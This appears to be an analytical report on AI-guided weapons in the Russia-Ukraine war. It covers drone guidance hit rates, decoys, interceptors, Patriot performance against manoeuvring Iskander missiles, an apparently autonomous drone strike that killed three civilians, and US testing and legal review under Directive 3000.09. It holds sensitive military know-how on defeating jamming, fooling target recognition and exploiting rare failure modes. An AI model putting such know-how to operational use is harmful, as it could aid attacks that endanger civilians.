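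Onboard guidance keeps a drone on target when jamming cuts its link to the pilot, provided the pilot can lock on before the drone enters the jammed zone. At first the recognition software worked only within about 300 metres of the target, which is roughly the edge of the zone. CSIS reports that the average range in combat later grew to about a kilometre. At 20 metres per second, the software then steers for the last 50 seconds, so a local jammer cannot stop the drone by cutting the pilot's link.

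In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with such features, about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million it ordered that year. CSIS gives these success rates for attacks by small drones:

| Who or what steers at the end | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Most pilots | 10–15% |
| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% |
| Onboard guidance | 70–80% |

CSIS also reports that a target that used to take eight or nine drones now often takes one or two. This fits the table, since a crew needs about eight drones per hit on average when each has a 12 per cent chance of success, and 1.3 when the chance is 75 per cent.

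### How far to trust the hit rates

The figures in the table come from interviews with people from several military organisations and companies, who agreed on them. That makes the figures more reliable than a single manufacturer's claim, but some of those companies sell guidance modules. The numbers also look like rough estimates. CSIS concludes that guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed, yet the success rates it gives, 10–20 per cent without guidance and 70–80 per cent with it, imply an increase of between three and a half and eight times.

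A drone's measured success rate depends heavily on whether the count starts at launch or at lock-on. A pilot can lock on only after flying the drone close enough to find a target. If half of all drones crash or lose contact before lock-on, a 75 per cent success rate after lock-on means that 37.5 per cent of launches succeed.

Some of the improvement comes from solving problems other than jamming. These drones are hard to fly, hills can block their signals, and the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late. Guidance software helps with all of these, so it would raise an ordinary pilot's success rate even without jamming. Guided drones succeed roughly twice as often as a highly skilled pilot without guidance, who succeeds perhaps 40 per cent of the time. Crews may also save the scarcer guided drones for good weather and large targets, which would make the software seem more effective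 than it is.

The definition of success is also loose. Ukrainian crews expect guidance to bring the drone within a "reasonable" distance of the target, not to hit a particular weak point, so a tank may survive a hit.

Even so, onboard guidance has probably made drones more reliable under jamming on balance. If the true success rate were only half the reported one, 35 to 40 per cent, it would still be more than double what most pilots achieve. Both sides have also kept investing in the technology, which they would be unlikely to do if it didn't work.

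An army can also overcome radio jamming without autonomy by steering a drone through a long optical fibre that unreels behind it. Both armies could do this, and Russia does. Gwara Media's *Russian fiber-optic FPV drone targets gas station in Kharkiv* (2026) reports that such a drone struck a petrol station on 2 July 2026 and injured three people. The fibre lets a person steer the drone until impact and could let them call off the attack.

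With onboard guidance, the pilot may lose that option. The pilot can still make small corrections after lock-on if the link survives. But the software is meant for cases where jamming cuts the link, and then nobody can intervene if a bus pulls up beside the target during those last 50 seconds. Guidance can therefore raise a drone's hit rate while removing a safeguard for bystanders, a loss that the hit rate doesn't measure.

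### Decoys and shared software

Jammers work less well against AI-guided drones, but an enemy can still hide targets or use decoys. Both armies use camouflage, inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS lists these among the most pressing problems for target recognition because they confuse both the software and its human operators. In the same paper, CSIS also credits AI with detecting decoys that would fool the human eye. Both claims may be true, since a network may recognise the inflatable tanks it was trained on but be fooled by those introduced a month later. Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their software for this reason.

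No published figure shows how much decoys have lowered the hit rate of guided drones, so this step in the cycle is the least well measured. Decoys can also make the reported hit rate higher than the true one. If 100 guided drones hit 75 apparent tanks and 15 of those are inflatable, the crews may report a success rate of 75 per cent although only 60 per cent of the drones hit a real tank.

The type of autonomy also affects whether a decoy must fool a person or software. A pilot who locks on to a target sees a poor video image from perhaps a kilometre away. Software that picks the target may respond to features that a person would ignore, so an object that looks nothing like a tank to a soldier could still be a good decoy.

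Ukrainian companies often build on open-source recognition software and train small models on small sets of images, which keeps costs down and makes retraining quicker. But it may also give an enemy a similar system to practise on, as with KataGo. The companies encrypt their finished software, and CSIS expects this to slow copying considerably, whereas an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks. Even with encryption, an enemy can still learn from watching what the drones attack.

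### Interceptor drones against attack drones

Ukraine also destroys drones with interceptor drones, which are much cheaper than air defence missiles. According to UNITED24 Media, interceptors now account for nearly 30 per cent of Ukraine's aerial kills, with success rates "as high as 95%" when AI assists them. The phrase "as high as" suggests that 95% is the best reported result, which might come from one good unit or one easy week. The average could be much lower.

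An attack drone that flies straight is fairly easy to intercept, because the interceptor can head for the point where the drone will be, but one that turns is harder. If the interceptor's pilot sees video that is two seconds late, an attack drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour is already 100 metres from where it appears and may have changed direction. Software on the interceptor avoids that delay, so there is good reason to expect AI to help most against drones that manoeuvre.

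Russia has been improving its attack drones too. Ukrainian military intelligence found a small Nvidia computer in a Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that the computer is believed to let the drone recognise targets and manoeuvre towards them without satellite navigation. This capability is inferred from the hardware, and is not evidence that the drone dodges interceptors.

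The interception rates for all Ukrainian defences against drones show no collapse. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, puts them at 89 per cent in July 2025, 84 per cent in August and 87 per cent in September. *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) reports that the rate for all Russian air attacks rose from 80.2 per cent in December 2025 to 90 per cent in March 2026. Ukraine's Defence Ministry credited new air defence systems and improvements to existing ones.

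These figures combine the results of interceptor drones, guns, missiles and jamming. They may also include weapons that nobody shot down. Atalan and Jensen's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* describes a count of interceptions that included weapons that went missing, probably because of electronic warfare. None of the rates separates attack drones that manoeuvred from those that flew straight. Measuring how well interceptors cope with manoeuvring would require published records of what each interceptor's target did and whether the interceptor hit it.

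Damage can also grow while the interception rate improves. According to NATO figures in Ракурс's *Украинская ПВО перехватила 90% дронов, но только 17% баллистических ракет*, Russia launched about 8,150 drones in May 2026 and Ukraine stopped 90 per cent of them. About 815 therefore got through, compared with 684 in August 2025, when the rate was 84 per cent. Russia had responded to a fairly reliable defence partly by sending more drones.

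### Patriot against the Iskander

Ballistic missiles are a much harder target because they dive steeply at several times the speed of sound. The Associated Press's *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) cites the Ukrainian Air Force as saying that Patriot is Ukraine's only system that can stop the Iskander-M, Russia's main ballistic missile. The newer type of Patriot interceptor, the PAC-3, has to collide with its target, so Patriot's software must predict exactly where the missile will be.

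Yurii Ihnat, the air force's spokesman, said in October 2025 that Patriot operates in automatic mode against ballistic missiles. He explained that missiles which weave as they approach make the collision point harder to calculate (Tyshchenko, 2025, *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective*). This comes close to Sharkey's problem of an unknown combat algorithm, since one side's software has to predict movements produced by the other side's software. But nothing published suggests that the missile reacts to the interceptor, so the two programs don't keep reacting to each other as the border drones do.

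Ihnat had raised the problem in May 2025. In August a US inspector general's report, citing the Defense Intelligence Agency, attributed Ukraine's difficulties in intercepting ballistic missiles to Russian improvements, including missiles that change course. TWZ's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles* quotes two examples from the report: on 28 June Ukraine shot down one of seven ballistic missiles (14 per cent), and on 9 July it shot down or "suppressed" seven of 13 (54 per cent).

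On 2 October, the Financial Times reported that Russia had modified the Iskander and the air-launched Kinzhal, citing Ukrainian and Western officials. The Moscow Times' *Russia Upgrades Missiles to Evade Ukraine's Patriot Defenses* (2025) summarises the report. The missiles now veered off course or dived steeply near their targets. The Financial Times also reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37 per cent in August to 6 per cent in September, although Russia launched fewer of them. Forces News' *Patriot-proof* notes that Patriot uses algorithms to tune its performance against a given weapon, so a change in the weapon's flight could well make Patriot less accurate.

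The drop is harder to interpret alongside the longer record in *Iskander*, an analysis by RUSI, a British defence think tank. The figures for late 2026 come from The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026).

| Period | Share intercepted | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, up to the summer | 20 of 128 (16%) | RUSI |
| June–September 2025 | 67 of 179 (37%) | RUSI |
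| August 2025 | 37% | Financial Times, in Tyshchenko |
| September 2025 | 6% | Financial Times, in Tyshchenko |
| 1–24 October 2025 | 14 of 78 (18%) | RUSI |
| May 2026 | 17% | NATO, in Ракурс |
| September–November 2026 | 26 of about 331 (8%) | The New Voice of Ukraine |

The counts do not all cover the same types of missile, and they differ even for single months. For August 2025, the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung gives 44 per cent and the Financial Times gives 37. Still, the table shows that Ukraine did unusually well in the summer of 2025. By October its results had fallen sharply from August, to almost the same level as in the early months of the year.

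The summer's success also came mostly from a few attacks. RUSI counted 50 attacks from June to September, and six of them accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions. In 36 attacks (72 per cent), Ukraine stopped nothing. If each missile had independently had a 37 per cent chance of being shot down, Ukraine should have stopped nothing in at most 63 per cent of attacks, and in considerably fewer given that the average attack had between three and four missiles. Interceptions were probably concentrated because some attacks met a well-supplied Patriot battery and most did not.

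Ukraine had only six batteries, according to RUSI. Let c be the share of missiles that come within reach of a battery with interceptors ready, and r the chance that the battery shoots down such a missile. Then

interception rate = c × r.

A fall in the published interception rate doesn't show whether Patriot is stopping a smaller share of the missiles within its reach or fewer missiles are coming within reach. If half the missiles come within reach and Patriot stops 74 per cent of those, the published rate is 37 per cent. It falls to 6 per cent if new manoeuvres mean Patriot stops only 12 per cent of the missiles within reach. It also falls to 6 per cent if Patriot still stops 74 per cent but only 8 per cent of missiles come within reach, because Russia has chosen other targets or the launchers are empty.

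RUSI partly avoids this problem by looking only at places known to have a Patriot launcher, such as Kyiv and Odesa. Results there worsened too, which is the best public evidence that r really fell. But the rate in those places had already dropped to 15 per cent in 2024, so a modification in 2025 can't explain the whole decline. A launcher may also be present but out of ammunition.

### Why the missiles got through

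RUSI considers three explanations and does not settle on one. Russia may have fired the Iskander on a higher and steeper path. The missile would then arrive faster and could turn harder, because the force available for turning grows with the square of its speed. But the PAC-3 has hit test targets much faster than an Iskander. The older interceptors that Ukraine also uses may cope less well.

The Iskander can also carry decoys, and better decoys would fit the reports of a software upgrade more closely than a steeper path would. RUSI found no direct evidence that the decoys had improved. It considers larger combined attacks an unlikely explanation, because Ukraine had faced them since the war began and, on some readings of the data, stopped a higher share of missiles when more came at once.

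RUSI cites a 2019 Russian engineering article that already describes the Iskander as constantly changing its path, so Russia may have improved an existing feature or begun to use it more. TWZ points out that years of combat have also given Russia many chances to collect information about Patriot. *Росія отримала сигнатури Patriot* (Купновицька, July 2026) reported that Russia might upgrade the Iskander again, with experts discussing decoys, manoeuvres and jamming.

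By the autumn of 2026, Ukraine had so few interceptors that its interception rates were nearly useless as a measure of Patriot's accuracy. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine needed to stop about 150 ballistic missiles a month but was receiving about 150 Patriot interceptors a year (Taradiuk, 2026, *Ukraine receives 12 Patriot missiles per month from US, Zelensky says*). If Ukraine had no other stock and every interceptor destroyed a missile, it would stop one missile in 12, or about 8 per cent. The New Voice of Ukraine reports the same rate for September to November. Axe (2026), in *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*, gives a rate of 7 per cent for October and expects no new Patriot missiles that winter.

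The altered flight paths probably made Patriot less reliable, since American and Ukrainian officials both say so and the technical explanation is plausible. Outsiders cannot tell how much less reliable it became. Russia may have gained at least as much from outlasting Ukraine's supply of interceptors, an adaptation that would work even against a weapon with perfect software.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

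On the afternoon of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at or near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. The first reports did not mention AI. The regional governor said that two people had died and nine were injured, including an eight-year-old boy (prm.ua, *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*). The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

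The fullest account appeared in August. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, New York Times reporter Kramer (2026) described what Ukrainian officers, drone experts and a forensic team had concluded from the wreckage. Russian operators had programmed the drone, a small type called Molniya, to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded.

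If this is right, the Molniya was an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, though a narrow one, because the software only chose an object at an address people had picked. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, told Kramer that these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

A pilot is very unlikely to have controlled this drone by radio, because the drones had no antennas and its group of about six sent no radio signals. But a drone on a cable, or one flying to fixed coordinates, would also send none. The small Nvidia computer is better evidence of autonomy, because a drone that only follows coordinates has little use for one. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the part was its Jetson Orin, which anyone can buy for a few hundred dollars. This shows that the hardware could run recognition software, but not what the software did on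 6 July.

The strongest evidence is the drone's software. Ukrainian officials said the computer was not encrypted and that they found pictures of the terrain along the route and code showing what the drone had been trained to attack. Independent experts do not appear to have examined that code. Meduza notes that the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, though the reporters saw two others of the same kind. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident. On balance, the Ukrainian account is credible, though it comes from one side in the war.

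It is not known why the drone hit the wall. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get round a building near the petrol station. One Ukrainian expert told Kramer that the drone's software had been trained in virtual reality, so a difference between the simulation and a real street could have caused the crash. Wind, a damaged wing or a poor camera image could also have caused it. None of these accounts attributes the crash to jamming, a decoy or any other countermeasure, so the case is not evidence that an enemy can steer an autonomous weapon onto civilians.

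It is also doubtful that a human pilot would have spared anyone. Russian forces were already attacking petrol stations. The oil company UKRNAFTA (2026) says they destroyed more than 30 of its stations in the first seven months of the year, and a person was steering the drone that hit the one in Kharkiv four days earlier. A skilled pilot might have flown round the wall in Zaporizhzhia and hit the propane tanks, which could have killed more people. Civilians were in danger because people had decided to attack a petrol station.

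Some experts told Kramer that AI weapons are potentially safer than bombs and shells, which fall without any check on what is below. A drone with a camera could in principle break off an attack when people are near the target, but no published account suggests that this one could do so. Its makers had apparently trained it to find tanks of gas, and even if it had done this perfectly, it would still have attacked a place full of civilians.

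Pilots have become prime targets in this war, and drones that operate without a pilot protect crews and resist jamming. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said that Ukraine had tested self-targeting systems in occupied Crimea.

Leaving the computer unencrypted was a mistake for Russia because it gave Ukrainian engineers a copy of the program to study and let investigators determine what the drone was programmed to look for. No report says that the engineers have used the copy to find a countermeasure. Ukrainian companies already encrypt their software. If Russia does the same, investigators may recover the wreckage after the next such strike but be unable to tell what the drone was programmed to hit.

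## What testing and legal review can show before use

In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could study the drone's program only after the drone had killed three people. Governments test weapons and have lawyers review them to try to learn earlier what a weapon will do. The main American rule on this is Directive 3000.09, which Sharkey criticized in 2013. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and revised it in 2023.

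### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required testing, training and doctrine that would "ensure" that weapons function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires only that these measures provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so, and it describes the adversaries as "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

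Both changes bring the requirement closer to one that testers could meet. No finite number of tests can ensure success against an enemy who may try anything, but testers can try to list the realistic countermeasures and test each one. The result then depends on how good the list is. In DARPA's experiment, Marines somersaulted past a robot for 300 metres, a countermeasure that few testers would have considered realistic beforehand.

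The revision is also less consistent than those phrases suggest. The stated aim of the 2023 directive's section on testing is still "to ensure" that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, with no limit on which countermeasures are covered. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive at the time, told reporters that the update was "not a major policy change" and was partly meant to clarify the language, according to Breaking Defense.

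Neither version gives a figure for how much confidence is enough. The 2023 directive makes a senior official responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it sensibly ties the standard of testing to the potential consequences of an unintended engagement. A weapon that might hit an airliner therefore needs stronger evidence than one that might hit an empty boat.

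The directive defines failure more strictly. Its definition still includes the causes Sharkey copied into his slides, such as decoys. A missile that chases a decoy has therefore failed even if every part of it worked, and its makers can't leave that case out of their figures. Under the definition, minimising failure also doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking.

Most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Since 2023, a modified weapon has also needed fresh approval if the countermeasures it is likely to face differ substantially from those the officials considered before. If the enemy changes and the weapon doesn't, its owners must watch for the change and test again where necessary, but the directive doesn't require new approval.

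Some weapons must pass tests but don't need senior approval. These include supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks, which was roughly Patriot's job in 2003. Weapons that home in on a target chosen by an operator are also exempt, which would include most of the guided drones in Ukraine.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the approval process when there is an urgent military need. The 2012 version of this waiver could not cover the legal review. The 2023 version has no such exception, although a separate provision still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reason, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

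### The update that President Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive and required a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, a commentary from the week of the deadline, described the update as still to be done. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, though it may have issued an unpublished one. The latest public text is therefore the 2023 directive. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) also gave January 2023 as the date of the last update.

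A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the defense secretary that a rapid update to the autonomous weapons policy could put American troops and allies at risk. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the revised policy compressed testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the memorandum reversed several of the previous administration's oversight requirements.

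The memorandum weakened some standards, but it still requires military AI to be both reliable and robust. A reliable system performs as required "under given conditions", while a robust one maintains its performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". An adaptive enemy tries to push a weapon outside its intended operating conditions, so a high reliability score is not enough if robustness is poor.

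The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would make the existing review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon's operational test office would have to ensure that weapons function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries, a requirement that goes back to the wording of 2012. However, the Pentagon's budget request for the same year as the bill proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds.

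### Three hundred trials without a failure

Suppose testers try a weapon 300 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

A weapon that fails in 1 per cent of uses has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure, and a weapon that fails more often has a smaller chance. After 300 trials without a failure, statisticians therefore call 1 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. With n such trials the bound is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a weapon fails less than once in 1,000 uses. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, an army that used the weapon 10,000 times could expect about 100 failures.

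Now suppose the weapon has a hidden flaw. One situation in 1,000 makes it fail 80 per cent of the time, and it works perfectly in all the others. The probability of failure in any one trial is 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008, and the probability that 300 trials miss the flaw is

(1 − 0.0008)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.79.

If a weapon fails only in one kind of situation, which arises in 1 of every 1,000 trials, and it fails 80 per cent of the time there, testers would need about 3,750 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one failure. If an enemy discovers that situation and creates it every time, the weapon fails in 80 per cent of uses.

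The testers concluded that the failure rate was below 1 per cent, which was correct under test conditions, where the true rate was 0.08 per cent. Their conclusion would carry over to combat only if testing and combat had the same mix of conditions, and the enemy made sure that they did not. Many more trials would eventually reveal this particular flaw, because the situation that triggers it sometimes occurs in testing, but no number of trials would reveal a flaw that appears only in situations the test range cannot produce.

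Trials may also be less independent than they look. If testers fire 30 shots a day for ten days, and the weapon's success depends entirely on the day's weather, they have ten independent trials instead of 300, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 26 per cent.

### Choosing which trials to run

An opposing team, often called a red team, can use the same 300 trials much better because it doesn't choose situations at random. Suppose the team studies the weapon and lists 50 situations that might defeat it, with a 70 per cent chance that the list includes the one that does. If the team tries each situation six times, it will almost certainly see a failure when that one is on the list, so its overall chance of finding the flaw is about 70 per cent.

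Engineers can run a million trials in simulation. They should see about 800 failures if the simulator reproduces the flaw, but none if it doesn't, however many trials they run. The next table assumes that, before testing, there was a 50 per cent chance that the flaw existed, and that if it does exist, there is a 60 per cent chance that the simulator reproduces it.

| Test | Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | Chance that it exists if the test finds nothing |
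|---|---|---|
| 300 random trials | 21% | 44% |
| 300 trials chosen by an opposing team | 70% | 23% |
| A million simulated trials | 60% | 29% |
| Opposing team and simulation | 88% | 11% |

After 300 random trials without a failure, the testers know little more about this flaw than they did before. The opposing team's failure to find the flaw is much better evidence that it doesn't exist. These results depend on the invented values of 70 and 60 per cent, and nobody knows the real values for any weapon. The bottom row is also correct only if the two methods miss flaws independently. If the same engineers write the team's list of threats and build the simulator, the list and the simulator will probably omit the same things, and the second method will add much less.

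An opposing team can't measure how often the weapon will fail in war. If the team makes the weapon fail in 40 of 300 trials, the weapon won't necessarily fail 13 per cent of the time in combat, because the team chose hard cases. The result also depends on how much time the team had, what it knew about the weapon and whether anyone rewarded it for success. A maker's report that ten engineers with a full copy of the program tried for three months to break it and failed is therefore much more informative than a report that the weapon passed red-team testing.

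Live tests also have physical limits. A team can't safely jam satellite navigation at full power near a busy airport, or fly an airliner past an armed weapon to see whether it fires. Simulation can cover such cases, and it is well suited to varying known quantities such as wind, speed and jammer strength. But the testers have to supply the physics, and a program can learn to exploit errors in the simulator, as a DARPA official suspected after the AlphaDogfight Trials.

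### Proofs about programs

With formal verification, engineers prove mathematically that a program has some property for every input that meets stated assumptions. A proof can therefore cover situations that nobody has tested.

Suppose a drone must never cross a certain boundary. It flies at 20 metres per second and needs three seconds to turn round, so it may travel another 60 metres while turning. Its estimate of its own position is never wrong by more than 15 metres. Engineers can then prove that the drone will never cross the boundary, whatever route it took, if it starts turning when it calculates that it is 75 metres away.

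If an enemy sends false satellite signals that shift the position estimate by 200 metres, the drone may be 125 metres past the boundary before it begins to turn, and 185 metres past it by the time it has turned round. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about the position error no longer holds. Engineers can still use the proof to see exactly what the enemy has to attack, and can add a second way of checking position.

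Target recognition is much harder to verify because nobody can write down which sets of pixels show a tank. Engineers can prove narrower claims, for instance that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 2 per cent won't change how the software classifies a particular image. A camouflage net changes the image by far more than that, so the proof doesn't cover it.

Proving how two opposing programs will interact requires either access to both programs or an assumption about the unknown one. In the border example, A's makers could prove that a fight would die down against some opponents, but not that B was one of them.

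### Testing again after a change

Tests of one version of a program are only indirect evidence about the next. The 2012 directive required a regression test after each change to check that the weapon could still do what it could do before. It also required tests of any new "operating state", such as searching, tracking or attacking. The Department of Defense kept similar rules in 2023, but gave its test office more discretion over how much retesting a change needs.

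Operating states describe software with hand-written rules better than software that learned from images. Suppose engineers retrain a drone's recognition network on 5,000 new pictures of decoys. The drone still searches, tracks and attacks, so it has no new operating state. But the set of objects that make it switch from searching to attacking may have changed in ways no engineer can list. The directive's general requirement to test changes would still apply, but checking the list of states would not show what had changed.

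Regression tests also concentrate on old problems. Later versions of KataGo held up well against existing ring attacks but lost to new ones. A weapon that passes all its old tests after an update has probably not become worse at handling known countermeasures, but passing is weak evidence of how it will handle whatever an enemy tries next.

The 2023 directive also added a test of adaptation. For weapons that use AI, testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the system on new data. Before a weapon enters service, officials must verify that its makers have shown they can correct unintended behaviour quickly enough. These requirements are useful because in Ukraine most adaptation has happened between missions, when engineers changed the software.

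Fast reprogramming conflicts with thorough testing. If the enemy introduces a new countermeasure every 30 days and fully testing an update takes 90 days, a fully tested update will always arrive too late. Repeating 300 trials for every weekly update would require 15,600 trials a year. In a long war, armies will probably use partly tested versions. They could limit the risk by testing most thoroughly for unintended engagements and accepting more uncertainty about missed targets.

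### Ranges, methods and secrecy

Good test methods are of little use without the staff and equipment to apply them. Ilachinski complained in 2017 that American tests were closed and scripted. Hawley found that Patriot crews still struggled when a test departed from its script.

The 2026 orders suggest that officials also thought the existing facilities were inadequate. The White House wanted a roadmap for computing resources that would include a test range for national security AI, if Congress provided the money. It also gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing such AI. The memorandum does not identify any enemy jammer, decoy or drone that American ranges cannot reproduce, so outsiders can't judge how large the shortfall is.

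*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an article from the Washington news outlet NOTUS, criticises the 2023 directive for not covering specific testing protocols for AI. This is partly fair, because the directive requires rigorous tests of whether the AI is robust but leaves the methods to other offices and sets no pass mark.

In *Defining Autonomy*, CSIS says people still think of an autonomous weapon mainly as the drone or missile. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs hundreds of drones may also select what to attack, and CSIS wants the directive's definition to include it. This would matter for testing, because engineers could find no fault in any individual drone and still miss a software error that sends 200 of them to the wrong village. An enemy could also target that one program for deception instead of each drone separately.

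It is unclear how strictly the Pentagon applies its own rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a spokesperson saying that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The secrecy is reasonable, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether the department has taken "sufficient confidence" to mean 300 random trials or months of attacks by a skilled team.

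### Can anyone test for the unanticipated?

Testing can cover some circumstances that a weapon's designers failed to anticipate, because other people or programs may find them. The Marines thought of the cardboard box, and the program that attacked KataGo found the ring attack without anyone suggesting it. Testers can recruit people who had no part in the design, keep their ideas secret from the designers, and try those ideas on the weapon. Sharkey thought that testing for unanticipated circumstances was not viable, which is true by definition if nobody at all has thought of them.

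They can also estimate how much they haven't seen. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised a method for this. Suppose an outside team runs 300 mock attacks, and 12 kinds of failure each turn up exactly once. The estimated probability that the next attack will produce a kind of failure not yet seen is

12/300 = 4 per cent.

A weapon isn't ready if tests are still revealing many new kinds of failure. Once the failures are all repeats, the testers have probably found most of those that the team attacking the weapon in tests can cause. This estimate assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones, so a more inventive enemy could still cause a new kind of failure.

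Testers can also check how a weapon behaves in situations it can't interpret. The directive requires a weapon that can't complete an engagement within its limits of time and area to stop or obtain further instructions. A team can present the weapon with dozens of unfamiliar objects and see whether it holds fire. The team doesn't need to predict exactly what the enemy will do, but the weapon does need to detect that something is wrong. KataGo estimated that it was almost certain to win until just before it lost, so a weapon with the same flaw might attack a school with full confidence.

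Sharkey was right that no amount of testing can guarantee success against every adaptive enemy, but he went too far if he meant that tests reveal nothing about surprises. His objection was strongest against the word "ensure", which the Pentagon has since dropped from its general policy.

Another answer to Sharkey is that armies should learn from use. CSIS argues that the United States should begin experimenting with autonomy in its own exercises now, because Russia is already learning from combat and "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". Exercises test weapons against soldiers who improvise, at much lower risk than war, but they help with reliability only if somebody records what goes wrong. The Senate committee's draft, according to the Arms Control Association, would require a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses; nobody published such a record for Patriot.

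Armies also have to act on test results. Testers knew before 2003 that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, so better tests alone would not have saved the Tornado's crew.

### What the lawyers have to predict

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also requires its many member states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a complete one before the weapon enters service.

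The law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. To apply these rules, a reviewer has to know roughly what the weapon will do, so the review depends on the tests. For example, a lawyer can't judge whether soldiers can lawfully use a drone in a town unless engineers can say when it will mistake a bus for an armoured vehicle.

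Reviewers generally consider a weapon's normal or expected use and don't have to foresee every possible misuse. Adaptive enemies make it harder to decide what is normal. Suppose the weapon that fails in one situation in 1,000 strikes civilians each time it fails. A reviewer who knew only the test results could reasonably approve it. Once an enemy has learned to create that situation, the weapon's users should expect a failure rate of 80 per cent against that enemy. The earlier approval may then be a poor guide to using the weapon.

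The weapon's owners may still be responsible for a failure that the enemy caused. Decoys and camouflage are lawful, so the owners should expect the enemy to use them. If the enemy unlawfully uses civilians as shields, the attacker still has its own duties towards those civilians.

A weapons review is also separate from the decision to make a particular attack, when a commander has to weigh expected civilian harm against expected military advantage. A weapon may pass review for use against warships in open sea but be unlawful to use in a crowded port, where a decoy could turn it towards a ferry. Reviewers can deal with some unpredictability by approving a weapon only for places where a mistake would harm few people.

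The law has never required perfect prediction. Artillery crews don't know exactly where each shell will land, and soldiers sometimes misidentify targets. But artillery crews can usually estimate how far their shells will scatter, and the enemy can't do much to change that. The error rate of a weapon that selects its own targets depends partly on what the enemy shows it, so a reviewer needs a range of error rates for different kinds of enemy instead of one average.

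Software changes make the lawyers' job harder still. In 2023 the Department of Defense explicitly extended legal reviews to modifications of autonomous weapons. This works if engineers release a few large updates a year. If they changed thousands of lines of code between flights, as the X-62A's engineers did, lawyers could hardly examine every change, so somebody would have to decide which ones matter legally. A weapon that learns during use would modify itself, possibly in the middle of a mission. Reviewers would have to approve limits on how it may change, and would need evidence that it stays within them.

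### Reliability and predictability at the United Nations

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so a single government can block a treaty. In 2019 the convention's members adopted 11 guiding principles, which call for legal reviews of new weapons, risk assessment during design and testing, and attention to safeguards against hacking and false data. The principles are not binding and set no minimum level of reliability or predictability.

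Since 2021 the ICRC has called for binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The rules would also ban those that target people, and would limit the rest. Austria and many other states support a treaty with a similar combination of bans and limits.

China supports a ban in principle but has described the banned weapons very narrowly. In a paper for the talks in 2018, it listed five characteristics of these weapons. One was that the weapon learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect, which is an extreme form of unpredictability. Another was that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. If the ban covered only weapons with all five characteristics, an off switch would be enough to exempt a weapon, however unpredictable it was.

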